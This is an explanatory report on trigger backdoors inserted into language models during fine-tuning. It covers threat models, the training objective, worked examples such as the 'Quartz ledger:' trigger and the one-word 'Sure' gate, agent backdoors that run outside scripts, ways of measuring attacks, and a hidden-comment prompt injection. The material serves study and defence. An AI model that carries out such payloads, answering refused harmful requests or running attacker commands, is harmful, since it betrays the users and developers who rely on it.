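# Trigger backdoors inserted during the fine-tuning of language models

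## Backdoors and fine-tuning: the basic ideas

A backdoor in a language model is a trained behaviour that appears only when the input meets a hidden condition. The trigger is whatever in the input meets that condition, and the payload is the behaviour it activates. On all other inputs the model behaves normally, so someone who tests it without knowing the condition will probably see nothing wrong. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a backdoor as a learned "conditional instruction" to perform a certain act when a certain phrase appears.

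AISLE's post *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes a harmless example. Several models were trained to repair security flaws in code. On code from any normal project, they were to fix only the flaw. On code from the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, they were also to add one line that writes a silly message to the system log. The extra line is the payload. The trigger is that the code comes from the Linux kernel, which a model can recognise from file paths and coding style, so there is no secret word to search for. The training also included other C programs and other operating-system kernels, where the models were to fix only the flaw. Such contrast examples, which resemble the triggered inputs but lack the trigger, teach a model which inputs should not produce the payload.

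Much of the early research on backdoors used triggers that worked like passwords. Researchers have since built triggers from long templates, topics, languages and raw vectors of numbers. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defences, argues that a trigger is now better understood as a class of conditional patterns than as a single string. If this is right, a defender who searches for one suspicious word may be looking for the wrong kind of thing.

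### How a language model reads and learns

A language model works on tokens, which are pieces of text such as words, parts of words and punctuation marks. Each token in the model's vocabulary is represented by a vector of numbers called an embedding. The embeddings of the input pass through a series of layers, often a few dozen. Each layer combines information from different positions in the text and transforms the vectors. After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. To write a reply, it picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. The model's weights are the numbers that determine how it does all this, and they include the embeddings.

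A trigger can be a particular token, a particular vector, or a property that the model's layers compute from many tokens together, such as a question's topic or language.

Developers first pretrain a model on an enormous body of text, where the task is to predict the next token. Fine-tuning is further training of that model on a smaller, chosen dataset. In supervised fine-tuning, the kind that matters most here, the dataset consists of prompts paired with the responses that the model should give. For a prompt *x* and a response made of tokens *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on, training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss

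L = −Σₜ log p(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁),

which means that it makes the written response more probable, token by token. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the response is a good one. Suppose that some prompts contain a trigger and come with the payload as their response, while the rest are ordinary prompts with ordinary answers. A model can lower its loss on both groups by making its answer depend on the trigger, and that dependence is the backdoor. A training example that someone has written or altered for this purpose is a poisoned example.

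Full fine-tuning updates every weight, which takes a lot of computing resources for a large model. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) needs fewer resources because it freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. For a layer with a *d* × *k* weight matrix *W*, LoRA trains a *d* × *r* matrix *B* and an *r* × *k* matrix *A*, where *r* is small, and the layer then uses *W* + *BA*. If *d* and *k* are both 4,096 and *r* is 8, LoRA trains 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% of the 16.8 million in *W*. People can save and share the added matrices as a small file called an adapter. Someone who downloads an adapter can load it alongside the original model or permanently add *BA* to *W*, in which case the resulting model has no separate adapter file to inspect.

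### From street signs to text

Research on backdoors predates today's language models. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) examined a risk that arises because training a neural network is expensive, so people hand the job to an outside company or start from a network that someone else has trained. They built an image classifier that read American street signs correctly, except that it mistook a stop sign with a small sticker on it for a speed-limit sign. The backdoor survived when they retrained the network to read Swedish signs, and the sticker still cut the new classifier's accuracy by about 25% on average. Whether backdoors survive later training remains an open question.

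Early attacks on text models also targeted classifiers, where the payload is a wrong label, such as marking a hostile review as friendly. Li and colleagues describe two such methods, RIPPLe and LWP. Later fine-tuning easily overwrites a backdoor that comes from poisoned data alone, so both methods manipulated the weights of a pretrained model before a victim fine-tuned it. Both needed a lot of poisoned data and tended to damage the model's performance on unrelated tasks.

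When a model generates text, a backdoor's payload can be anything the model can write, rather than just a label. Instruction fine-tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, also gave attackers a new way to insert backdoors. Organisations often collect instruction data from crowdworkers and open-source communities, and Li and colleagues point out that such data is hard to vet.

### Four kinds of access

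What attackers can achieve depends on what they can touch. Li and colleagues distinguish four kinds of access.

Most published attacks assume that the attacker can only add training data, and that someone else trains the model without knowing which examples are poisoned. *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring* (2026) describes an attacker who contributes a small set of examples but cannot alter the victim's model architecture, optimiser or training settings. The assumption is realistic because developers do assemble training data from public repositories, forums and benchmarks. The attacker chooses the trigger, the payload and the wording of the poisoned examples, but cannot ensure that the model will learn the backdoor from them. In attacks on code models, a poisoned program must also compile and behave as the original did, and its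 trigger must be rare in natural code so that ordinary inputs do not activate the backdoor.

An attacker who can change weights has much more control. They can read and modify any parameter, including the embeddings, then test the result and try again before anyone else sees the model. The difficulty is getting the altered model into use. The attacker might publish it as a new model or break into a company's model storage. Even then, the attacker cannot control what the victim does with the model, and the victim may well fine-tune it again.

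Publishing an adapter falls somewhere between the two. The attacker trains a LoRA file using any data and settings they choose, then uploads it to a sharing platform, where others download it and merge it into their models. The attacker has full control of the adapter but no control over the victim's training, the underlying model, or any other adapters that a user may combine with it.

An attacker can also be a customer of a fine-tuning service, where a company keeps the weights on its own servers and customers upload data to get a customised model. This resembles the first position, except that the attacker may supply the whole dataset rather than a small share of it, and can query the finished model to check whether the backdoor works. The attacker never sees the weights, and the company can screen the upload and decides how the training runs.

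These differences affect how any result in this field should be interpreted. For example, a high success rate for an attacker who trained the whole adapter is little evidence of what someone who contributed a few dozen examples could do.

### Where the subject ends

Prompt injection is the attack most easily confused with a backdoor, since both can involve a hidden string that makes a model misbehave. In prompt injection, the attacker puts instructions into text that the model reads while it works, without changing the weights. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Azure DevOps MCP Flaw Lets Hidden PR Comments Hijack AI Review* (2026) describes an example from Azure DevOps, a Microsoft service where programmers propose and review code changes. A connector lets AI agents read those proposals. The security firm Manifold Security hid a comment in the description of a proposed change. The comment was invisible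 on the web page, but the connector passed the full text to the reviewer's agent, which then read a confidential page in another project and posted it where the attacker could see it. Deleting the comment ends the attack. A backdoor trigger need not contain instructions, because the link to the payload is already in the weights and is copied along with the model. Li and colleagues exclude prompt-only attacks from their survey.

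Alignment drift is any marked departure from a model's original safety policy after further fine-tuning. The model may answer harmful requests that it used to refuse, or start refusing innocent ones. Drift changes the weights, as a backdoor does, but no trigger in the input controls the bad behaviour. Li and colleagues cite work by Qi and colleagues, who found that a small number of adversarial examples badly weakens a model's refusals and that even harmless-looking instruction data can erode them. In their own experiments, Li and colleagues also saw purely benign examples compromise the safety training of instruction-tuned models. One attack can cause both drift and a backdoor, and the general loosening of refusals may then be easy to mistake for the backdoor.

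Weight editing can also create a real backdoor, without fine-tuning. The survey describes one such method, BadEdit, which treats the trigger and its target output as a fact to store in the model. It relies on the theory that certain layers store knowledge as key-value pairs, and it rewrites the weights of chosen layers so that the trigger retrieves the attacker's output. The edit has to work wherever the trigger appears, so BadEdit computes it from several such pairs, along with clean samples that protect normal behaviour. It still needs some data, but only about 15 samples, and there is no fine-tuning run or poisoned training set for anyone to find.

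How well such edits work on current models is less settled. In Li and colleagues' tests, weight-editing attacks that had succeeded on earlier models were much less effective on modern open ones. However, Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes a newer technique, Lazarus, which plants a short payload by editing fewer than ten neurons, the small computing units inside a layer. TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* describes a test with ten edited neurons in a model of eight billion parameters. The model, acting as an agent, worked normally on a server repair for three turns, until an ordinary connection error triggered the payload and it told the terminal to download and run an outside script. The weaker results may therefore reflect particular editing methods rather than weight editing in general. Surveys differ in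 how they classify these attacks. *A Survey of Recent Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, by Zhao, Jia and colleagues (2025), sorts attacks by whether they use full fine-tuning, parameter-efficient fine-tuning such as LoRA, or no fine-tuning at all.

Pretraining poisoning happens earlier than any of these. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned 0.1% of the text they used to pretrain small models, then trained the models further on clean data. They gave the largest model 32 tries at each test prompt. It produced the attacker's command at least once on 92.7% of the prompts when the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path, but on only 10.5% when the trigger was a rare string.

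### Demonstrations and real attacks

Much of the present concern is about agents, models that run commands and edit files as well as write text. A backdoored coding agent may run its payload before anyone has looked at it, whereas someone still has to read and believe what a backdoored chatbot writes. In November 2026, Microsoft's security researchers and its AI Red Team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, published a post on the supply chain of post-training, the stage that turns a pretrained model into a usable product. In the post, *Trained to betray*, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn that poisoned datasets and poisoned model checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can lead to remote code execution, in which an outsider's commands run on the victim's machine. Developers routinely take datasets and checkpoints from other people. A team that fine-tunes a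 coding model may have made neither the dataset nor the checkpoint it starts from, and has no easy way to inspect either one fully.

Academic work on the same threat now includes tests in tools that programmers use. *Kerkoporta* (2026) describes a backdoor that its developers implanted with LoRA, using roughly 15,000 coding tasks, and evaluated inside three coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex. This setting is more realistic than a bare model answering test questions, but it is still a laboratory one, in which the same people planted the backdoor and measured it.

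Attackers have reached the supply chain of AI agents with conventional malware. Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft’s official Python agent framework* (2026) reports that on 17 November 2026 two malicious versions of Microsoft's toolkit for building agents appeared on the main public index of Python packages. The package had about 190,000 downloads a month. The added code collected passwords and access keys and ran whenever Python started, whether or not anyone used the toolkit. It was in a file, not in anything a model had learned, and three security companies found it by examining the package. The incident is good evidence that attackers can publish agent software under a trusted name, but it does not show that they have planted a backdoor in a model's weights.

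Real attacks using learned backdoors are much less well documented publicly. Researchers created all the learned backdoors described above. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) reports that Microsoft has not observed attackers using Lazarus, but that statement covers only this one technique. Kevin Kirkwood, chief information security officer of security company Exabeam, told ITPro in *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* that the research warrants preparation but that the "framing gets ahead of the evidence". That seems a fair description of the public record, but it is less useful as reassurance, because a successful backdoor would show nothing unusual until its trigger arrived, and even then an investigator might attribute the result to an ordinary model error or a prompt injection.

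## What a backdoored model learns and how it is measured

Li and colleagues define a trigger backdoor by what the model learns during fine-tuning, which they call "conditional anomaly mappings". A mapping assigns an output to each possible input. For a language model, that output is a set of probabilities over possible replies, so a backdoored model may produce the payload on most triggered inputs but not all.

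An anomaly is a departure from normal behaviour, so identifying one requires a baseline. If a model already answers every harmful request, a trigger for answering them changes nothing. "Conditional" means that the departure depends on the input, unlike in alignment drift.

The definition strictly requires the payload to appear "only when" the input meets the condition. Few real models are that precise, and Li and colleagues require only "relatively normal" behaviour on untriggered inputs when they classify published attacks. In practice, a backdoor is a matter of degree, measured by how much more often the payload appears with the trigger than without it.

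### The training objective

The usual way to write down the attack is the one that Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, use. The attacker chooses a trigger *t* and a function *g* that applies it to a prompt. If *t* is a phrase, *g*(*x*, *t*) might be that phrase followed by the prompt *x*. The attacker pairs each altered prompt with a chosen response *y*\*. The victim then trains on the clean pairs and the poisoned pairs together, which means minimising

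L = −Σ log p(*y* | *x*) − Σ log p(*y*\* | *g*(*x*, *t*)),

where the first sum runs over clean pairs and the second over poisoned pairs. This is the ordinary fine-tuning loss, with each whole response written as a single *y*, so an attacker need only contribute data.

A simplified case shows how much a model can reduce this loss by learning the trigger. Suppose that every prompt has one normal answer and one payload answer, that 1% of the examples are poisoned, and that the model ignores the trigger. It minimises its average loss by giving the payload a probability of 1% on every prompt. The loss is then −log 0.99, or about 0.01, on each clean example and −log 0.01, or about 4.6, on each poisoned one. A model that uses the trigger can bring both close to zero. For a model that ignores it, the loss on each poisoned example rises as such examples become rarer, reaching about 6.9 when only 0.1%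 are poisoned. Real training is messier, but the calculation makes it less surprising that a small number of examples can have a large effect.

The function *g* does not have to insert a word. Iwahana and colleagues also study attacks in which *g* rewrites the prompt in Shakespearean style or gives it an unusual sentence structure. The notation still implies that someone starts with an untriggered prompt and alters it.

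### From inserted text to a condition

Some triggers are part of the user's prompt from the start, and the attacker may never touch the conversation. If the trigger is a topic, such as a particular politician, a user triggers the backdoor by asking about that politician, and removing the topic would leave no question. Similarly, if the trigger is German, a user triggers the backdoor by writing in German, without first having an English prompt to translate.

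It is simpler to start with a condition *c*(*x*) that is either true or false of any input. The loss becomes

L = −Σ log p(*y* | *x*) − Σ log p(*y*\* | *x*),

where the first sum now runs over training prompts for which *c*(*x*) is false and the second over those for which it is true. For an inserted phrase, *c*(*x*) is "*x* contains the phrase", and *g* is just a convenient way to make prompts that satisfy it. For a topic, *c*(*x*) might be "*x* is about this politician", and for a language, "*x* is in German". In AISLE's repair models it was "this code comes from the Linux kernel". One formula covers all of these, which counts in favour of treating triggers as conditional patterns. It doesn't show which conditions a model can actually learn, though. Only experiments can do that.

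The attacker's intended condition is the set of inputs for which *c*(*x*) is true. The model is trained on only a finite number of examples of *c*, and many other conditions may fit those examples equally well. The model's activation set is the set of inputs on which it shows the payload after training. The attacker wants the two sets to coincide, but the loss does not guarantee that they will.

A tester can run the same prompt with and without an inserted trigger phrase, so that the trigger is the only difference. This isn't possible when the trigger is a topic, so the tester needs prompts on neighbouring topics for comparison. Li and colleagues did this for a backdoor that made models respond to prompts about the programming language Python with a line of code that prints a silly message. They tested 200 prompts about Python and 200 about other subjects of the same kind. Across three models,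 the line appeared in 64.5% to 71.5% of the answers about Python and in at most 1.5% of the others.

### A worked example: "Quartz ledger"

Khilar (2026), for example, fine-tuned small models in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* to answer questions about capital cities, including questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. If a user asks for the capital of Peru and says they think it is Quito, the model should answer Lima.

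Khilar poisoned some of the training pairs by putting the trigger phrase "Quartz ledger:" in front of the question and changing the answer to agree with whatever the user suggested. This agreement with the user is the payload. The training set had 12 examples for each of 171 capitals, or about 2,050 in total, and 12.5% of them (roughly 256) carried the trigger.

Khilar then tested each model on 96 triggered and 96 untriggered prompts. A working backdoor in these experiments has an attack success rate (ASR) near 1.00, meaning the model follows the wrong suggestion on almost every triggered prompt. Clean accuracy, the model's accuracy on untriggered prompts, is about 0.88, roughly what it would be without the backdoor.

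The suggestions in the triggered test have to be wrong. If a user correctly suggests Lima, a model that agrees with the user and a model that would answer correctly without the suggestion both say Lima, so the test can't detect the payload.

The clean accuracy also gives a rough upper limit on false activations. When the model wrongly follows a bad suggestion without the trigger, it gives a wrong answer, so this can happen on at most about 12% of the untriggered prompts. The true figure may be much lower, since the 12% also includes capitals that a small model gets wrong by itself.

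### Teaching the model where the condition ends

Every poisoned example in this dataset starts with "Quartz ledger:", but the model may not learn that exact phrase as the trigger. It could learn to agree with the user whenever a prompt contains "Quartz", contains "ledger", or starts with any odd phrase and a colon. If all the clean prompts lacked such a phrase, each of these rules would fit the training data perfectly. The backdoor could then activate on many prompts that don't contain the attacker's exact phrase.

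Contrast examples rule out the wrong trigger conditions. Khilar's data included prompts that began with "Quartz tally:", "Basalt ledger:" or just "Note:", all with honest answers. A model that agreed whenever it saw "Quartz" would have a high loss on the "Quartz tally:" examples, as would a model that reacted to any phrase with a colon on the "Note:" examples. The condition that best fits the data is close to the combination of "Quartz" and "ledger".

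Khilar added these phrases for a different reason. The paper tests a method for reading a trigger from a model's weights, and without the extra phrases the method could succeed merely by detecting that some opening phrase was special. Khilar reports no model trained without them, so the experiments don't measure how much they narrowed the activation set. The case for contrast examples here rests on the loss, and their effect on the loss is limited to the cases they cover. The data described so far don't determine whether "quartz ledger" in lower case, or the same two words in the middle of a sentence, should count as the trigger. Activation on such near-variants has to be measured separately.

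A separate set of contrast examples may not always be necessary. In the Python experiment, Li and colleagues mixed their poisoned examples, 1% of the total, into a dataset of 52,000 ordinary instructions and responses. The ordinary data may have contained enough programming questions that weren't about Python to teach the model to limit the backdoored behaviour to Python. An attacker who relies on this depends on the victim's data containing questions that are similar to the trigger but don't include it.

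### The measures

Three numbers describe a backdoor reasonably well when they appear together:

- Attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs on which the payload appears.
- False activation rate is the share of untriggered test inputs on which the payload appears.
- Clean accuracy is how well the model does its ordinary task on untriggered inputs.

ASR estimates the share of inputs meeting the intended condition that are in the activation set, and the false activation rate estimates the share of other inputs that are in it. Both depend on the test inputs. A model might never show the payload on ordinary questions but show it on half of the questions that contain a phrase resembling the trigger. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) therefore also reports near-trigger accuracy, the share of inputs with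 a similar but different trigger on which the model behaves normally.

Researchers count successes differently depending on the task. For classifiers, Li and colleagues count only test inputs that the model originally classified correctly and whose correct label differs from the attacker's. If the payload is to label a review "negative", getting that label on a review that really is negative doesn't show whether the backdoor worked. The capital-city test uses wrong suggestions for the same reason.

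For backdoors that make a model answer harmful requests, Li and colleagues define ASR as one minus the refusal rate, and they detect refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot". This method is easy to run but crude, because a nonsensical reply that contains no refusal counts as a successful attack. They therefore also use other models to judge whether the reply is harmful.

How often the model refused requests before the attack matters even more. In one of their tests, Li and colleagues added a backdoored adapter to two models and found an attack success rate (ASR) of about 95% for a Llama model and 90% for a Qwen model. Only the Qwen result is good evidence that the attack worked, because that model had refused 98% to 99% of the test requests before they added the adapter. The Llama model had refused at most about 2%, so there was hardly any refusal for the attack to remove.

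A defence that lowers ASR from 100% to 5% has not achieved much if it also ruins clean accuracy, so Li and colleagues report both measures before and after the repair. They also check the false activation rate afterwards, because a poor repair can make the model behave abnormally on inputs it handled correctly before.

### When the model learns the wrong condition

Researchers sometimes report a high ASR for a model that has barely learned the condition. The clearest example is *BadAgent* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2024), which fine-tuned three models to work as agents in an operating system, an online shop and a web browser, with half of the training data poisoned. The trigger could be a phrase in the user's instruction or something the agent came across while it worked, such as a product listing. The payload was an unwanted action, such as running an outside script. ASR was at least 85%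 for every combination of model, task and training method, and the agents never performed the unwanted action on clean inputs.

Li and colleagues repeated the operating-system task on smaller models, using the phrase "you know." at the end of the instruction as the trigger. Each training set contained 156 clean examples and either 156 poisoned examples (a poisoning rate of 50%) or 31 (16.6%). In the table, "Instruct" marks a version that its developer had already trained to follow instructions.

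| Model | ASR at 50% | False activations at 50% | ASR at 16.6% | False activations at 16.6% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 100% | 5% | 90% | 0% |
| Llama 3B | 100% | 100% | 20% | 15% |
| Llama 3B Instruct | 100% | 85% | 70% | 35% |
| Qwen 4B | 100% | 70% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 4B Instruct | 100% | 100% | 15% | 0% |

At the higher rate, every model has a perfect ASR. Llama 1B has learned something close to the intended condition, but Llama 3B also produces the payload on every clean input, so the trigger makes no difference. By the definition at the start of this section, Llama 3B doesn't have a backdoor.

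Li and colleagues also ran the usual check for side effects, measuring how often each model correctly followed its instructions on clean inputs. Every model in the table scored 100%, including the two that showed the payload on every clean input. A high score on this check therefore doesn't show that the false activation rate is low.

It isn't clear why the larger models failed. Li and colleagues suggest that full fine-tuning may have taught them the payload as a general pattern. Wang and colleagues had used variants of LoRA, but Li and colleagues could not get LoRA to install the backdoor in their smaller models, so the two studies differ in both model and training method. The result is also odd because a model that ignores the trigger should have a high loss on the 156 clean training examples, and training should have corrected that. Perhaps training stopped too soon, or the single-step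 test with a keyword search made the models look worse than they were. Li and colleagues say that the role of the training method needs a direct comparison.

When triggered inputs are rare, even a false activation rate that looks tolerable in a table can mean that most activations come from untriggered inputs. If 1% of inputs to Llama 3B Instruct at the lower poisoning rate carry the trigger, then 100 of every 10,000 inputs are triggered, and at an ASR of 70% the payload appears on 70 of them. The other 9,900 are untriggered, and at a false activation rate of 35% the payload appears on 3,465 of them. Only 70 of the 3,535 activations, about 2%, come from triggered inputs. Such a model would give an attacker very little secrecy, since its owner would often see the payload.

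These rates come from a small test. Every figure in the table is a multiple of five, as it would be with 20 test items. Li and colleagues don't report the number of test items, but Wang and colleagues split their data 8:1:1 into training, validation and test sets. If 156 clean training examples are eight tenths of the data, the test set has 19 or 20.

A false activation rate of 35% on 20 items means 7 activations, with a standard 95% confidence interval of about 18% to 57%. The conclusion about Llama 3B Instruct holds across this range, because even at a rate of 18%, fewer than 4% of its activations would come from triggered inputs.

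The good result for Llama 1B is less certain. Li and colleagues call its 90% ASR and 0% false activation rate at the lower poisoning rate ideal for the attacker, but zero activations in 20 items is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%. At that rate, only about 6% of the model's activations would come from triggered inputs. Even a 1% false activation rate is high when the trigger is rare, and ruling out a higher rate with the same confidence would take about 300 untriggered inputs with no activations.

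### How many poisoned examples it takes

Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples matters much more than their share of the training data. Adding clean data may therefore weaken a backdoor less than the poisoning rate, which researchers often use to describe attacks, would suggest. Most of their work concerns pretraining, where 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

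They found the same pattern in fine-tuning when they trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed the request. The training data contained harmless instructions with normal answers, harmful requests with refusals, and poisoned examples that paired a harmful request and the trigger with a harmful answer. They varied the amount of harmless data and the number of poisoned examples, and ran each combination five times. For a given number of poisoned examples, the amount of harmless data made very little difference to the attack success rate. The models still refused harmful requests when the trigger was absent or when the request ended in a similar phrase.

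This fits the simplified calculation above. Harmless examples without the trigger don't train the model to change its behavior when the trigger is present, so adding more of them doesn't counteract the backdoor. Based on their pretraining experiments, Souly and colleagues hypothesize more specifically that a model may need a certain number of successive weight updates that include poisoned data to learn the backdoor. When they put many poisoned examples into each update, the model needed more poisoned examples in total.

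In their fine-tuning experiments, Souly and colleagues always included exactly as many refusals as poisoned examples, and the refusals act as contrast examples. The results show that harmless data hardly dilutes the attack, but they don't show how many poisoned examples an attacker would need if the victim's data contained few refusals or a great many.

In the BadAgent replication, Li and colleagues describe the drop from 50% to 16.6% as a change in the poisoning rate, but they made it by cutting the number of poisoned examples from 156 to 31 while keeping the clean data the same. The Qwen models may have failed to learn the backdoor because 31 examples were too few, regardless of their share of the training data.

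The "near-constant" finding is best read as a claim about what happens when someone adds more clean data and leaves the rest of the attack unchanged. It doesn't give one number that works everywhere, since the same 31 examples gave an ASR of 90% on Llama 1B and 0% on Qwen 4B. The training method also matters. When Wang and colleagues poisoned 20% of their data and used one variant of LoRA, ASR was over 90% for web browsing but 35% for the operating-system task. Another variant gave a high ASR even at low poisoning rates.

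### One word of agreement as the whole payload

Tan, Huang and Li (2025), in *The 'Sure' Trap*, found that screening responses for harmful content isn't enough to catch poisoned examples. In all the examples so far, the poisoned responses contain the behaviour that the attacker wants. Tan, Huang and Li instead took harmful requests that a model had refused, added a single trigger word to the end of each, and used the one word "Sure" as the response. The training data also included ordinary instructions and, as contrast examples, an equal number of other harmful requests with refusals. It contained no harmful answers.

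Once the fine-tuning data contained about 50 poisoned examples, two Llama models with one billion and eight billion parameters began their replies to new harmful requests with "Sure" nearly every time the trigger was present. They often went on to answer the request. For the smaller model, ASR levelled off at around 80% with the trigger and stayed below 15% without it. The threshold of about 50 barely changed as the whole dataset grew from 1,000 to 10,000 examples, which agrees with the near-constant counts that Souly and colleagues reported.

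The training loss helps explain how one word can do this. The chance of a harmful answer that starts with "Sure" is the chance that the reply starts with "Sure" multiplied by the chance that it then continues harmfully. Fine-tuning pushed the first factor close to 1. The second came from what the model had learned before fine-tuning, and was between 60% and 80% in these experiments. Tan and colleagues call the word a behavioural gate. Li and colleagues describe related research suggesting that current safety training mainly constrains the first few tokens of a reply. If that is right, a model that has already begun to agree is past the point where most of its refusals happen.

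Tan and colleagues' separate count of replies that begin with "Sure" also shows how the condition forms. With few poisoned examples, the rate of "Sure" without the trigger varied a lot from run to run, and it varied more for a common word, "make", than for a rare one such as "xylophone". By 50 to 100 examples, the rate had fallen close to zero. The models seem to have learned the response first and where to stop using it a little later. Since hardly any untriggered replies began with "Sure" by then, the harmful answers that remained without the trigger were probably due to alignment drift and not false activations of the gate, a difference that a single ASR figure would not have shown.

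Past the same threshold of about 50 examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo instead replied "Sure" to almost every triggered request and then stopped, so its ASR was close to zero. Tan and colleagues take this as a sign that its stronger safety training separates agreeing from giving harmful content. But the model may simply have copied the poisoned responses, which also ended after "Sure". In either case, it had learned a trigger that reliably changes its behaviour, and a test that looked only for harmful answers would have missed this.

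The effect is weaker when the poisoned prompts are also harmless. Tan and colleagues removed all harmful requests from the training data and added the trigger to ordinary prompts, with "Sure" as the response. The one-billion-parameter Llama model then answered about 20% of harmful requests with the trigger and about 5% without it, and the "Sure" response became reliable only with more than 150 poisoned examples. GPT-3.5 Turbo again gave almost no harmful answers. Most of the danger in the main experiment therefore seems to depend on harmful requests in the training prompts, and a developer can screen for those even if every response looks innocent.

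## Triggers made of words, phrases and long templates

The simplest text trigger is one rare token. RIPPLe, the attack on pretrained classifiers that Kurita and colleagues published in 2020, used tokens such as "cf". A model can detect such a trigger from the presence of a particular embedding anywhere in the input. Few clean examples contain the token, so little in the training data contradicts the association, and users seldom activate the payload by accident. But rare tokens also look out of place, so a filter that scores how well each word fits its context would easily flag "cf" in "the soup was cf cold".

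A fixed sentence made of ordinary words gets past such a filter more easily. Dai, Chen and Li used one in 2019 to put a backdoor in a text classifier. Suppose an attacker adds "I finished my tea on the balcony" to restaurant reviews, intending the whole sentence to be the trigger. If no clean review mentions a balcony, the model may learn to react to "balcony" alone. Because the sentence appears word for word in every poisoned example, a search for repeated passages might also find it.

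*Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2023) describes a trigger with several parts, scattered across the instruction and the text it applies to. The payload should appear only when all the parts are present, so the model has to learn a logical "and". This lets an attacker use common words, because ordinary prompts will rarely contain all of them. If two words each appear in 1% of ordinary prompts, independently of each other, both appear in only 0.01% of them. A defender who tests one word at a time will never activate the backdoor, and testing every pair from a vocabulary of 50,000 words would take about 1.25 billion tests.

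To learn that a trigger requires all of its parts, a model needs contrast examples that contain some parts but not all, like those that Khilar used for "Quartz ledger:". A four-part trigger has 14 incomplete combinations, but the model probably learns the requirement mostly from examples that lack just one part. If it adds up evidence from the parts and doesn't react to any three of them, it shouldn't react to two.

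A trigger can also be a sentence structure, with no fixed words. *Backdoor4Good* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites 2021 work by Fanchao Qi and colleagues as an example and notes that people find such triggers harder to spot. "The soup was cold when it arrived" and "When it arrived, the soup was cold" contain the same words, so a search for suspicious words finds nothing. To distinguish them, a model must recognize that the second opens with a subordinate clause, which depends on how several words relate to each other. (Writing style is another trigger without fixed words, but it usually affects vocabulary as well as grammar.) Because people use subordinate clauses all the time, ordinary text can activate the trigger by accident, and a structure rare enough to avoid this may sound stilted.

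### Whole instructions, and labels that stay correct

Instruction-tuned models often receive a description of a task followed by the text to work on. In *Instructions as Backdoors* (2024), Xu and colleagues put the trigger in the description and left the text unchanged. For a dataset of restaurant reviews, the normal instruction might be "Is this review positive or negative?", while the poisoned examples use "What did this diner make of the meal?", so the model has to recognise a particular wording of the task. They generated such instructions automatically by giving ChatGPT examples with swapped labels and having it infer an instruction from them.

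According to Li and colleagues, instruction triggers worked better than triggers placed in the text, even at very low poisoning rates. The backdoor also transferred to more than ten tasks that the poisoned data did not cover. Xu and colleagues suggest that larger models may be more vulnerable because they follow instructions better. This is plausible, since a model that already follows instructions closely has less to learn than one that must learn to respond to a random token. Most of the tests used classification, so it is less clear how well the attack works when a model writes free text.

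Xu and colleagues inserted a backdoor using clean-label poisoning, in which every training example keeps its correct label. In ordinary poisoning, an attacker adds the trigger to a negative review and labels it "positive", a mistake that anyone reading the example can see. In a clean-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger only to reviews that are already positive. The dataset is still misleading because the trigger always appears with the same label.

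Once a model can do the task, learning a trigger reduces the loss much less on correctly labelled examples, which clean-label attacks use, than on mislabelled ones. Suppose a model gives the right label a probability of 95% from the text alone. Its loss on a mislabelled example is −log 0.05, or about 3.0, and the trigger is the most useful cue for reducing it. Its loss on a correctly labelled example is −log 0.95, or about 0.05, so there is almost nothing to gain. Early in training, a model that cannot yet do the task and gives both labels 50% has a loss of about 0.69 whether the label is right or wrong, and a fixed phrase is an easier cue to learn than the meaning of a review. This may be why clean-label attacks work at all, although the calculation ignores most of what happens in real training.

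Help Net Security's *A nearly undetectable LLM attack needs only a handful of poisoned samples* describes ProAttack, a clean-label attack whose trigger is a prompt. The attacker chooses a target label and puts the trigger prompt in front of some of the examples with that label. All other examples get a different, ordinary prompt. Once the model has learned the association, putting the trigger prompt in front of any input produces the target label.

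ProAttack's developers report an ASR close to 100% on several classification benchmarks, with clean accuracy about the same as without the attack. In some cases six poisoned examples were enough. The attack also worked on a model that summarised radiology reports. Four existing defences lowered the ASR on some datasets, but none did so consistently. Shuai Zhao, the first author, told Help Net Security that people often reuse prompt templates they find online. If a popular template is the trigger, innocent users will activate the payload.

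Zhao and his co-authors propose LoRA as a defence. Fine-tuning with a low rank substantially reduced the ASR and mostly preserved clean accuracy, but the ASR rose again at higher ranks. They explain this by saying that a backdoor requires changes to all of a model's parameters. That can't be true in general, because Cao, Cao and Chen (2023), in *Stealthy and Persistent Unalignment on Large Language Models via Backdoor Injections*, planted very reliable backdoors in Llama models with a form of LoRA, though at a fairly high rank and with payloads in the training data. A more cautious reading is that a small adapter has little spare capacity, and fitting clean-label data hardly requires it to learn the trigger.

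### Why realignment removes short triggers

Cao and colleagues studied whether an attacker could remove a model's refusals in a way that safety testing would not detect and realignment would not reverse. Plain fine-tuning on harmful answers meets neither condition. In their tests, two Llama-2 chat models and GPT-3.5 Turbo answered between 94% and 100% of 300 harmful requests after this fine-tuning. Any audit would detect that, and light realignment brought the figure back to 0%.

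They therefore trained a backdoor, using three kinds of training pair:

- harmful requests with the trigger, paired with compliance
- harmful requests without the trigger, paired with refusals
- harmless requests, paired with ordinary helpful answers

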